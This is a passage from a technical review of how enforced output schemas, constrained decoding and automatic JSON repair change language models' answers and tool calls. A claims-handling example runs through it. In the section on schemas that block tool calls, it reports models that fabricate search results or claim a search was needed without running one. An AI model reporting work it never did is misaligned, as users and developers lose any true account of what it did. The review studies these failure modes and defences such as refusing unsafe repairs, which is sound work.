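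AdapTrack's largest gain comes from a test that Li and colleagues designed to trigger the problem. They took 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose names have a longer prefix in version 2, and asked models to call them without saying which version was in use. When it was version 2, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B named the right function in 11.0% of cases with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub that use such functions, the largest relative improvement was from 29.8% to 41.4%, for StarCoder2 7B. Gains were much smaller on general programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of these tasks, the largest relative improvement was from 64.2% to 69.2%. AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking did when the old names were valid, and about 60% more often when they were not.

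To compare the methods on the same task, Parys and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 1,034 questions into database queries and counted how many queries returned the right result.

| Method | Correct results | Outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7% | 10.00 |
| Markov chain | 56.9% | 10.00 |

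On this task, the distortion from masking accounts for the five-point gap between masking and the exact methods. Even plain rejection sampling was practical because the model already wrote valid queries about half the time. With a stricter format or a weaker model, the exact methods could need many times more computation.

Speed helps to explain why masking remains the usual choice in commercial and open-source software. Özgü and colleagues try to keep that speed with SHIM, a program that learns to estimate c from 1,000 free outputs per grammar, using information that the masking software already has about its position in the grammar. SHIM takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and its full versions reduce the KL divergence from the target by a factor of four to five. There is proof that its output has the right format, but not that the proportions are right. Melcer, Gonugondla and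 colleagues (2025), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, also accept some distortion in return for less computation. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on, rewarding good complete outputs. This may well produce better answers, but it changes the probabilities that define output intent, so it can't be said to preserve the original model's intent.

None of these samplers can return an answer that the schema excludes, but they leave different evidence. With rejection sampling, about six in ten attempts at the insurer's claim would contain the words "insufficient evidence", and the insurer could keep those attempts. Masking produces no such text, but it computes the total probability of the allowed tokens at every step, so the software could record that it blocked 60% of the model's probability at the decision field.

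## Whether a required format changes or removes the model's answer

A required format can affect the model's answer in three ways. Asking for the format in the prompt changes the model's input, and so its probabilities. Enforcing the format blocks tokens, which can distort the relative probabilities of the answers it allows. The format can also exclude an answer, so that no permitted output expresses it. A better sampler can correct only the distortion from blocking tokens. The insurer introduces all three effects when it switches on its two-value schema, so comparing decisions before and after wouldn't show which of them turned "insufficient evidence" into "deny".

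Middleware does only the blocking and the exclusion. The request matters here because its effect is easy to mistake for the mask's, and much of the early research made that mistake.

### The first measurements and a reply

Most of this debate goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely*, in which Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared five models' answers in ordinary prose with their answers in JSON, XML and YAML. The strictest of their three methods for getting a format was JSON mode, a setting offered by OpenAI and Google, which they assumed works by blocking tokens. A looser method only asked for the format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer in prose and then asked it to convert the answer. On maths and other reasoning tasks, scores generally fell as the method got stricter, but on classification tasks they often rose. JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably better at choosing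 a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and Tam and colleagues suspect that narrowing the range of possible answers reduced mistakes.

One large loss of accuracy came from the order of the output fields, which JSON doesn't dictate. In a task called Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode outputs all put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before working through the problem. With GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's newer schema feature, Tam and colleagues measured 86.1% accuracy on Last Letter, against 83.1% in prose. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, accuracy was still about three points lower with the schema (91.7% against 94.6%).

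In November 2024 .txt, a company whose business is constrained decoding, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected mainly that the prompts differed. A JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt wrote a better prompt and ran it on Llama 3 8B, which scored 77% with the mask and 73% without it. The masked runs also scored slightly higher on the two other reasoning tasks.

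The complaint about the prompts is sound, and it matters more than the new scores. The four-point difference on Last Letter is six questions out of 150, from one model, and the company had an interest in the result. Kurt's schema also accepted only answers of exactly four capital letters, which gave the sampler information about the right answer as well as its format. Another of Kurt's checks has held up well. The same recorded prose answers scored 35% with a strict text pattern extracting the result, 57% with a second language model, and 61% with a few looser patterns. Scores in this field therefore depend on how easily an answer can be extracted as well as on whether it is right.

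The effect of constraints also seems to depend on training. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, often did better under constraints. Models trained further to follow instructions often did worse on generation tasks, but their performance on classification stayed about the same.

### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

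In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt fixed and switching only the mask. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For the reasoning tasks, every format had a place for working before the answer.

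For the open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, 36 of them with the request alone and three only with the mask. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 57.3% without it and 55.7% with it, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers. Broken formatting explains little of the drop in accuracy, because the scoring tried to recover the answer from outputs that didn't parse.

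These averages understate how many answers change. Lee and colleagues found that, of the questions a model got right in free text, it got 25.9% wrong in the required format with the mask and 24.1% wrong without it. If these figures and the accuracy figures describe the same runs, the request alone turned about 15 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. Since accuracy fell by only about 4 points, 10 or 11 must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model may not answer a question the same way twice. Even so, a four-point loss in accuracy can occur while about a quarter of the correct answers become wrong, which matters to a customer whose claim is among them.

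Flips are most common where the format changes the length of the answer. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free ones, typically by a couple of hundred tokens. The flip rate exceeded 40% among the outputs that were shortened or lengthened the most. This pattern was almost the same with and without the mask. Models seem to write out less of their working when asked for a set format, and letting them answer in prose first and reformat afterwards raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average.

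These results look inconsistent with those of Reddy and colleagues, who found that the mask hurt a model's performance on maths problems far more than the format instructions did. The formats probably explain the difference. In their example, the object has only an "answer" field. Without the mask, a model can ignore the instruction and work through the problem anyway, but with the mask it has to answer immediately. The 1.6-point figure applies to formats that leave room for reasoning, so a developer whose schema has none shouldn't rely on it.

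Requiring a format mostly didn't hurt the commercial models. When the format was requested but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano all scored slightly higher on average than in free text. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt Claude or Grok either. Only the older GPT-5 nano showed the usual loss, which was 5.2 points when the format was only requested and 8.0 when it was enforced. Four small models from three companies are a small sample, but they show that a required format doesn't always make a model worse at reasoning.

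GPT-5.4 nano was the one exception. On the maths problems, it lost 59 points when the software enforced XML and 29 with LaTeX, but none with JSON. The model had stopped calculating and was filling the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." A program that checks only whether the XML is valid would accept these answers. Given the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this didn't carry over to other grammars.

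### Why a mask cannot make a permitted right answer less likely

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits the right answer.

For a given prompt and the reasoning the model has already written, the mask can't lower accuracy on a question, which is the probability of producing the right answer. The format permits the right answer, so the mask never blocks any of its tokens. It only divides the answer's probability by the product of the feasible masses, as the previous section described. No feasible mass is greater than 1, so accuracy can't fall, and it rises if the mask removes any probability along the way to the right answer. Accuracy also can't fall with a sampler that always takes the most likely token. If each token of the right answer was the most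 likely at its step before, it still is after the mask blocks other tokens.

The same division causes the distortion described earlier, and the two results are compatible. The mask moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones, so no valid answer loses any, but some may gain a lot and others almost nothing. In the PyTorch example, the right function gained about one percentage point, while a wrong one that also exists became the likeliest output. The mask helped by the standard of the proof, but it also changed the kind of error that was most common. Most errors would otherwise have been calls to a function that doesn't exist, which fail as soon as somebody runs the code. Most are now calls that run and return the wrong numbers.

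The insurer's "approve in part" example shows the same thing. Masking didn't change the probability of "deny", so if denial was right, it didn't change accuracy on that claim either. But it did change the kind of error, which accuracy doesn't measure. With the mask, every error is a payment in full, whereas without it most would have been an unlisted answer that the insurer's software rejects.

The proof's conditions are also harder to meet in practice than they sound. The proof assumes the reasoning stays fixed, but a mask that covers a whole JSON object also covers the "reason" field and may change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues treat that case separately and conclude that the effect can be positive or negative. The proof also counts only one exact string as correct. Models often wrap JSON in a code fence (a line of three backticks before and after), which most programmers would accept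 or strip without thinking. Nguyen and colleagues count such an answer as wrong because neither the prompt nor the schema allows the fence. They acknowledge that anyone who accepts it can't rely on the proof, since the mask removes an answer that person considers correct.

That choice produces some large gains. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% when the mask was applied. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained JSON outputs had parsed, so the gain came from making the outputs parseable rather than from improving the model's arithmetic.

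The paper's more informative experiments separate the format from the content. Llama 3 8B reasoned freely about the Last Letter task and then gave its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% both with no mask and with a mask that enforced only the JSON. When the schema also required a four-letter answer, the score rose to 71.0%. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", which the length rule changed to "oyaa". The mask brought the delivered answer closer to the model's reasoning, but only because every correct answer in that test has four letters. If a question had five names, the same rule would guarantee a wrong answer.

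In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested a mask that excluded the model's words but not their meaning. The prompt asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good", "Favorable" and "Impressive", or "Bad", "Critical" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Nguyen and colleagues find it promising that most answers survived. The result is also a warning for anyone who writes a list of permitted values, because several reviews in every hundred received the opposite label even though a word for the original verdict was still available.

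### Losing an abstention that the format allows

Each tool name in a list represents a different action. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calling, also known as function calling, because a grammar there determines which answers are possible as well as their format. The grammar is most likely to exclude the option of calling no tool.

Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, took up that case. The test used 200 user requests, each in two versions. Both versions offered ten tools. In one of them a tool suited the request, and in the other none did, so the right answer was "None". The prompt told the model to say so when no tool applied. Lee ran three sizes of the open model Qwen3, in English and in Korean, under three conditions with an identical prompt:

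- free, with up to 256 tokens in which to answer and explain
- one line, with no mask, but with generation stopped at the first line break
- choice list, with the same single line and a mask that permitted only the ten tool names and "None"

The middle condition is included because a grammar both blocks tokens and determines where the output ends, and comparing free answers directly with masked ones combines the two effects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for requests with no suitable tool and then for requests with one.

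| Qwen3 model | No tool fits: free | One line | Choice list | A tool fits: free | Choice list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

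In English, the smallest model's rate of correct abstention was 29.5 points lower with the choice list than with free answers, even though the list included "None". Correct abstention clearly fell in four of the six rows and clearly rose in none. But accuracy at choosing a tool when one was needed improved in every row. Averaged over both kinds of request, the choice list raised accuracy by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have seen an improvement.

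For the smallest model in Korean, limiting the answer to one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and adding the choice list raised it by 19.5. Without the middle condition, both effects would have been missed, because the net drop was only 0.5 points.

A difference in scoring probably explains how "None" can become less common when the format permits it, despite the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. They count one string as right, whereas Janghoon Lee accepted any output that contained "None" before the name of any tool. All the runs used the most likely token at each step, so a one-line answer that began with a bare "None" should have survived the mask. The abstentions that disappeared presumably took a form that the list didn't accept, perhaps with other words before "None". Once the mask had blocked that beginning, the model had to choose among eleven unfamiliar ones, and "None" was not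 necessarily the most likely.

The measured probabilities fit this account fairly well. In English, the list typically removed about 70% of the first-token probability for the smallest model and 38% for the middle one. For the two larger models, a correct abstention was more likely to disappear when the list had removed more probability, but the smallest model showed no clear relationship. A separate prediction, that Korean speakers would lose more of their abstentions than English speakers, was false.

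The choice list also did some good. It turned 698 responses that were wrong in the one-line format into correct abstentions, and Lee examined the original responses. In 545 of them, the one-line output contained no readable answer. The other 153 contained a readable but wrong answer, so the list did change the model's decision. None of the 698 was a correct decision marked wrong only because of its wording. Lee concludes that a grammar makes output readable without changing the model's judgement, which is true of nearly four-fifths of these repairs.

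But on requests where a model's one-line abstention was right in both languages, the list turned 841 of 2,810 correct abstentions into the name of a tool. A program that receives a tool's name will normally call that tool. The unreadable output would instead have caused an error and alerted the developer.

These are very small models, and the prompts were plain text to continue rather than the chat format that Qwen3's documentation describes. Every prompt without a suitable tool included two worked examples with the answer "None", which should have made abstaining easier. Larger models may well lose much less. Even so, listing an abstention among the permitted values doesn't guarantee that the model will choose it as often as it would without the list.

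### Tool calls that a schema makes impossible

A schema can also remove an action, such as a web search, that nobody had thought of as one of the model's answers. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the trading assistant at its authors' company had stopped looking things up. In the paper's main test, the assistant received an enquiry about 2,000 reels of LED strip lights. It had to search the web for the buyer, check product standards in a knowledge base, and return a JSON object with four fields.

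The test covered six open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron 3 Super and four versions of Qwen with 35 to 397 billion parameters) and one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. All six open models called tools in every run without the schema and in no run with it. GPT-5.4 mini called tools in every run under both conditions.

The main comparison uses a single prompt, run five times per condition. That would be weak evidence of a tendency, but it is more persuasive as evidence of a mechanical block, and more than 200 further queries to one of the Qwen models also produced no tool calls. The rate stayed at zero when the schema had one to three fields, when the instructions demanded a search, and when the interface was set to require a tool call. Training on up to 6,000 additional examples didn't help, because training changes the model's probabilities and the mask overrides them afterwards.

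The paper traces the cause in SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. Qwen's tool calls begin with a marker whose first character is "<", but the mask requires the output to open with a brace. The paper states that "<" cannot appear anywhere in the output, but JSON allows it inside a string. A marker there would be text in a field, and no program would run it as a tool call. The trace covers only SGLang and Qwen's marker, so the explanation is likely but less certain for the other model families.

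The outputs the models produced instead are more troubling than the missing calls. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled in the buyer's background with the words "Simulated Web Search Results", although it had not run a search. Some outputs contained a field saying that a search was needed, but no search followed. All of these outputs can pass a schema check. The software did not warn the developers that the mask had prevented a tool call, and they found the reason only by reading its source code. A salesperson who relied on the report would have had even less chance of noticing that the search never happened.

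The remedy is to split the work into two passes. The model first runs with its tools and no schema. The software then adds the tool results to the prompt for a second pass, which has the schema and no tools. In the company's system, the share of sessions with tool calls rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and the final output still always matched the schema. This method requires an extra round of generation and a longer prompt.

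### The claim with missing papers

The insurer can work out what happened to its incomplete claim by running it many times in four set-ups: with no format, with the format described in the prompt but no mask, with a mask that permits "insufficient evidence" as a third decision, and with the real mask. The prompt should be identical in the last three, so that each change from one set-up to the next isolates one effect.

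A prompt that describes a choice between "approve" and "deny" implies that one of them must be right, so the model may favour those answers before the software blocks anything. Suppose this lowers the share of runs that answer "insufficient evidence" from 60% to 40%. The middleware has not yet changed any output, and the abstention is still readable in 40% of runs. Adding a mask that permits all three answers might shift this figure in either direction, as it did for Qwen3, but the real mask permits only "approve" and "deny" and therefore reduces it to zero.

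The proof by Nguyen and colleagues no longer helps at that last step, because the right answer isn't among the permitted ones. Accuracy on incomplete claims is 0% however good the model is. If an improved version assigned a 99% probability to papers being missing, the schema would discard that 99% and settle the claim by whichever of the two wrong answers had the larger share of the remaining 1%.

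The insurer could easily miss this in its own tests. If the test set contains only complete claims, the mask can't lower the score as long as the reasoning is unaffected, and will probably raise the score by preventing malformed answers. But if 5% of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day are incomplete, the 62.5% to 37.5% split worked out earlier means roughly 310 denials and 190 payments a day that the model would mostly not have chosen.

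Neither drafting nor a two-pass method can return the model's abstention while the schema has only two values. With the two-pass method, though, an insurer that stores the first-pass text can later find the claims where the model abstained.

The obvious fix is to add a third value, but the experiments suggest doing so carefully. The value should be close to the words the model uses when unconstrained, since the Qwen models mislabelled more reviews when they had to use substitutes. It should begin with a different token from the other values, for the reason given in the case of "approve in part". The reason field should come before the decision. The insurer should also measure how often the model chooses the new value on incomplete claims, with and without the mask, because the average over all claims can be good despite a heavy loss on incomplete ones.

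### Where providers put a refusal

OpenAI lets a safety refusal override the schema. The response then carries a separate text value named "refusal" instead of the output the schema describes. OpenAI promises valid JSON only if the response contains no refusal and was not interrupted early. The program can check for an interruption using a second value, "finish_reason".

The company's newer Responses interface separates refusals from ordinary text differently. According to *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent*, a reference page from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, a refusal is a piece of content with its own type, "refusal", and a text such as "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request". A program has to check the content's type before it tries to read the decision. A program that looks only for ordinary text would find none and, depending on how it was written, might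 report an error or fill in a default.

This design is better than forcing a refusal into the form. Without a separate value for refusals, a model that declined to assess a claim would have to answer "approve" or "deny". With one, the deployer can see that the model declined and can tell the customer.

The feature still doesn't cover missing evidence. According to OpenAI's current guide, developers no longer need to worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". This helps with most forms, but under the insurer's schema "insufficient evidence" is an invalid enum value, so the feature blocks it as reliably as it would block a nonsense word. The response to the incomplete claim is then a valid object with the decision "deny" and no sign of a refusal or an interruption. Nothing in it would lead the insurer's software to treat it differently from a denial made with high confidence.

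## Automatic repair of malformed output

Without masking, some outputs do not fit the format, and repair software edits them afterwards. Unlike masking, repair leaves an original to compare with the edited version.

Some repairs require more guesswork than others. A repair is uniquely determined if every reasonable reading of the damaged text gives the same values. The table lists six common repairs, ordered roughly from least guesswork to most, with constructed examples from the insurer's claims.

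| Repair | Before | After | Uniquely determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the wrapping | `{"decision": "deny"}` inside a code fence | `{"decision": "deny"}` | Yes, if there is one object and the text around it adds nothing |
| Fix commas and quotes | `{decision: "deny",}` | `{"decision": "deny"}` | Yes, unless the damage is inside a text value |
| Close a cut-off value | `{"amount": 12` | `{"amount": 12}` | Only if the last value was complete |
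| Convert a type | `{"amount": "1200"}` | `{"amount": 1200}` | Yes, if the text can stand for only one number |
| Rename or drop a field | `{"payout": 1200, "not_before": "1 March"}` | `{"amount": 1200}` | Only if the old name fits one field and the dropped field had no effect |
| Have a second model rewrite it | `{"decision": "ask Dr Adler first"}` | `{"decision": "deny"}` | No |

The order is rough because the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its risk. Closing a cut-off value adds only one or two characters, but the missing text could have been anything.

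### Wrapping and punctuation

Baccianella (2025), in *json_repair*, a Python package for fixing malformed JSON, describes models' mistakes as "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content". That is true of a trailing comma or an unquoted field name, because fixing either leaves the values unchanged. It is less certain for the prose and comments that the package also removes. Deleting "Here's the data you requested" loses nothing, but the insurer's model could write "I can't assess this without Dr Adler's report, but if I have to choose:" followed by an object with the decision "deny". Extracting only the object would remove the model's statement that it can't assess the case and leave the denial.

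When a value contains quotation marks, as in `{"reason": "the letter says "no cover", see page 4"}`, the software has to work out which marks belong to the text and which end it. A model may also write one object and then a corrected version. The package has a strict mode that raises an error when the input contains several top-level objects, repeated field names or other ambiguities, but developers have to switch it on.

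Atallah (2025), in *Response Healing*, announced a service of this kind at OpenRouter. Customers who opt in have their JSON responses repaired before their own program receives them, at no charge and typically in under a millisecond. The announcement gives a week of figures for 18 models, including these:

| Model | Requests | Valid JSON before | Valid JSON after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,620,000 | 99.61% | 99.92% |
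| Grok 4 Fast | 488,000 | 92.89% | 94.87% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 196,000 | 82.54% | 97.39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 155,000 | 98.22% | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 235B | 113,000 | 88.02% | 99.98% |

The announcement's title claims a reduction in defects of over 80%, which half of the 18 models reached. Across all 18, weighted by requests, invalid outputs fell by about 64%, from roughly 112,000 to 41,000. Grok 4 Fast accounts for most of the remaining ones.

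These figures count outputs that parse but don't measure how many of the roughly 72,000 repaired outputs kept their meaning. Nobody can check, because OpenRouter ran the analysis without storing any responses, which protects customers' privacy. Most of the repairs were probably harmless if they mainly involved fences and commas, but the announcement doesn't break them down by type.

Atallah says the feature repairs only syntax, so wrong field names, missing fields and wrong types pass through unchanged. But the announcement's list of processing times includes a category called "Type Coercion", so the feature may not be strictly limited to syntax. OpenRouter's documentation page, *Response Healing*, says the feature can't repair a response cut off by the token limit. Yet its example of a missing bracket, `{"name": "Alice", "age": 30`, looks exactly like a response that stopped early. An age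 of 30 is very likely complete, but an amount of 12 might be the start of 1,250, and there is no way to tell from the text alone.

### Output that stops too early

Strict JSON offers some protection against truncation. An object ends with the brace that matches its first one, so an object that has been cut off is never valid. A program that accepts only valid JSON therefore rejects every truncated tool call. Repair software that adds the missing brace removes this protection.

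Suppose an agent at the insurer has to delete a folder of old drafts. The model's complete call would be:

`{"command": "rm -r /srv/claims/2019/drafts"}`

The output reaches its length limit after "2019", so the harness receives:

`{"command": "rm -r /srv/claims/2019`

Adding a quotation mark and a brace gives:

`{"command": "rm -r /srv/claims/2019"}`

Because `rm -r` deletes a directory and everything in it, the shell now deletes all of that year's claims instead of one folder. Every later check passes, since the JSON is valid, the schema requires only text, and the directory exists. But the deletion matches neither the contract meaning of the emitted text, which denoted no action because the tool's rules require valid JSON, nor the free answer, which named a smaller directory.

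In *agent-harness-rs*, an open-source library for running agents, one function closes open strings and brackets in this way. If the result still doesn't parse, the function cuts text from the end until the rest forms a valid object. A deletion call cut off at `{"path": "/srv/claims/2019", "dry_run"` would become `{"path": "/srv/claims/2019"}`. A dry run only lists what a command would delete, so the repair would turn a test into a real deletion. If the function can't salvage anything, it returns an empty set of arguments, on the principle that "empty args beat a failed turn". It keeps a record of its changes.

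Developers disagree about whether such repairs are acceptable. In March 2026, giulio-leone's *fix* proposed one for LiveKit Agents, a framework for building AI agents. Some users were losing about 10% of their tool calls to truncation, particularly with GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service. In the bug report's example, the "success" field arrived intact with the value "true" and only the explanation after it stopped mid-sentence, so closing the unfinished string does little harm.

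A reviewer, rajveerappan, objected that the same repair could send a tool incomplete arguments. Arguments cut off at `{"arr": [{"a": 1` might have continued with `"b": 2`. If the software can detect the damage, the reviewer argued, it might as well ask the model again. giulio-leone conceded that the repair can change the meaning but argued that without it the user gets nothing, that a retry may be cut off too, that a later check catches missing required fields, and that the software logs a warning.

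The point about retries is fair, because a model that hits a fixed length limit once will often hit it again. The check on required fields is a weaker defence, because it would catch a call with no path but not one whose path is too short. A log entry reaches the developer only after the tool has run.

nonoqing, working on another agent, found a narrower rule. That agent repairs truncated calls only when they write a new file, and marks them as recovered. Shell commands and edits to existing files still fail with an error, because running part of a command is unsafe. The repair also refuses to invent a value if the text stops between a field's name and its content. This follows the cost of being wrong more closely than a general rule does, since half a report is usually easy to notice and finish.

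In *fix*, a change to an agent maintained by the Qwen team, sundapeng (2026) reports that some providers label a truncated response "stop", the code for a normal ending, instead of "length". A program that checks that label as instructed would miss the truncation, and could leave a half-written file that nobody knows is incomplete. The agent now checks for unfinished JSON itself, overrides the wrong label and rejects the affected file edits.

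Software can also cut a tool call short by acting too soon. gr2m (2026), in *fix(security): prevent streaming tool calls from finalizing on parsable partial JSON*, fixed this in Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. For five providers, the toolkit treated a tool call as finished once the text received so far was valid JSON. gr2m's example is a call containing a query and a limit of 10, in which the limit is lost. A colleague objected to the example, and this can't happen with well-formed output, for the reason given above. It can happen when the model closes the brace too early. The new test uses `{"query": "test"}, "limit": 10}`, from which the old code kept the query and dropped the rest. The corrected version waits for the end of the response. A later Vercel release also stops tools from running automatically when the model's response ended for an unsafe reason.

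### Converted types and missing values

Many type errors have only one sensible correction. Speakeasy's *Tool call healing*, documentation for a product that connects models to tools, describes models that put a whole object inside quotation marks. The software turns `"{\"lat\": 123, \"lng\": 456}"` back into an object with two numbers, but only if the tool expects an object there and the result fits the schema. For other errors, it sends the model a description of the problem so that the model can try again.

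A conversion becomes a guess when the text has more than one reading. A German claims handler would read `"1.200"` as twelve hundred, while JSON's number rules make it 1.2. A policy number such as `"00417"` loses its leading zeros if the schema wrongly defines it as an integer. *agent-harness-rs* drops an optional field whose value is null if the schema doesn't accept null. In a request to update a record, `"reviewer": null` could mean "remove the reviewer", whereas leaving the field out would normally mean "keep the current one".

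That library commits these schema-based repairs only if the result satisfies the whole schema, and otherwise restores the original arguments. This prevents half-finished repairs, but a wrong value of the right type also satisfies the schema.

Repair software has the most discretion when values are missing. When a developer gives *json_repair* a schema, it fills in absent fields, converts "yes" and "no" to true and false, and deletes fields the schema disallows, even if the original JSON was valid. In an optional salvage mode, it fills a missing required field only when it can infer a "safe" value, which can be the first entry in the field's list of permitted values.

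For the insurer, this could decide a claim. Suppose the model avoids the choice between "approve" and "deny" by leaving the decision out:

`{"amount": 0, "reason": "Dr Adler's report is missing"}`

The insurer's list begins with "approve", so salvage mode would add `"decision": "approve"` regardless of the claim. If the person who wrote the schema had listed "deny" first, it would add "deny" instead.

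Salvage mode also drops list items that it can't repair. The package's documentation illustrates the mode with two records, one with a score of 85.6 and the other with "N/A" where the schema requires a number. "N/A" was the only way the model could abstain, but under the stated rule, salvage mode drops the whole record. A program that averages the scores would then give 85.6, with no sign that one of the two was unknown.

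### Renamed and dropped fields

Ronacher found that Claude Code repairs some malformed output, mostly silently. For example, it accepts "old_str" for "old_string" and "path" for "file_path". Its file-editing tool changes one file and replaces one piece of text with another, so there is little doubt which fields these names refer to. A similar rule would be riskier in a claims program with separate fields for the amount claimed and the amount paid, because "amount" alone could refer to either.

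Claude Code also drops unknown fields. In Ronacher's tests, Claude models invented fields such as "notes" and "cost", but also "matchCase", "forceMatchCount" and "in_file", which read like conditions on the edit.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent misnamed filters to 15 public research databases. Ten of the databases ignored at least one such filter and returned the count for the unfiltered data with a success code. The largest of these counts was 691 times too high. These databases are the receiving programs rather than middleware, but a harness that drops the filter before sending the request has the same effect.

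Dip and colleagues then gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine of the databases, and the agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When the harness instead rejected any parameter missing from a database's published list, the error message gave the model a chance to find the right name, and the rate of wrong counts fell to 21.0%.

Tolerance in one harness might also make models less reliable in others. In one user's session with Pi, the harness that rejects unknown fields, Claude Opus 4.8 produced invalid edit calls about 20% of the time. Sonnet 5 had the same fault, but older Claude models did not. Ronacher could not reproduce the fault with a single fresh request. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved the failure rate, and constrained decoding for tool calls eliminated the errors in these tests.

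Ronacher hypothesizes that Anthropic trains newer models in Claude Code or something much like it. If the harness silently discards an invented field, the edit succeeds and the model receives its reward, so training does little to discourage the mistake. Ronacher also suggests that the models are so used to Claude Code's edit format, which has an optional extra field, that they expect one elsewhere. That could produce the same errors even if the training harness were strict. Anthropic's training methods are not public. The 20% comes from a session chosen because it showed the problem, so it isn't an estimate of the overall error rate.

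### A second model as the repairer

Fixed rules make the same change every time, and a developer can read them. A second language model can repair damage that nobody anticipated, but it can also replace an answer with a more ordinary-looking one. In the table's last example, "ask Dr Adler first" becomes "deny", which fits the schema and reads naturally.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a file-writing tool that could remove backslashes it treated as mistakes and also pass content to a model for correction. According to amelidev, in *fix(core-tools): resolve Jupyter Notebook and JSON corruption in write_file*, the tool damaged JSON files and Jupyter notebooks, which mix code and text. If a JSON file contains `"first line\nsecond line"`, for example, replacing `\n` with a real line break makes the file impossible to parse. The main fault was in removing escapes, so this case is weak evidence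 against using a second model to correct output.

The proposed fix exempts certain files from both steps. It began with two file types in June 2026. An automated reviewer then kept finding more that needed protection, and the list grew to include YAML, lock files and many kinds of settings file, with XML and CSV suggested next. The list did not include ordinary source code, which also contains legitimate backslashes. According to settings documentation hosted by Mintlify, correction by a second model is off by default in Gemini CLI, so users have to turn it on.

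Some coding tools use a second model for every edit. The main model writes only the changed lines, with a placeholder for the rest, and an "apply" model merges them into the complete file. There can be more than one way to merge them, because a short edit doesn't specify where some lines belong. A developer can compare the old and new files to see whether anything outside the requested edit changed, but this check isn't possible when the output is a one-word decision.

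### Measured benefits and harms

The best evidence for repair comes from a test in *Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) that checks the outcome as well as the format. *Beyond Prompts* describes PRISM, a program that improves a harness by analyzing its failures and leaves the model unchanged. PRISM can rewrite the prompt and add rules that intercept tool calls. One kind of rule makes a "silent correction" by rewriting malformed arguments before the tool runs. Another blocks the call and explains the error to the model, and a third blocks the call until a necessary step has happened.

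On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of multi-step tool use, a case counts as a pass only if the tools end in the correct state. The original harness passed 51.0% of cases. Changing only the prompt added 5.8 percentage points on average, while changing the prompt and adding rules added 14.2. In one example, the model wrote "expression" for an argument named "math_expression", a mistake that a prompt can make less common and a renaming rule corrects every time.

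The 14.2-point gain does not measure the effect of silent correction alone, because the winning harnesses could combine all three kinds of rule with a better prompt. The gains also depended on keeping the rules narrow. When Zhao and colleagues let PRISM edit the harness's behaviour freely, the gain fell to 6.5 points on this test, and from 14.9 to 4.7 on a test of customer service for a simulated shop. They warn that loosely restricted edits can change what a tool call does, and advise developers to review and test the generated rules before using them.

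One of the shop rules is a good alternative to silent correction. The model sometimes matched an item to the wrong order from the same customer. The middleware had a record of which items belonged to which order. It blocked the call and sent the model the number of the order containing the item, although it could have substituted that number itself. The model then had to decide whether the order or the item was wrong.

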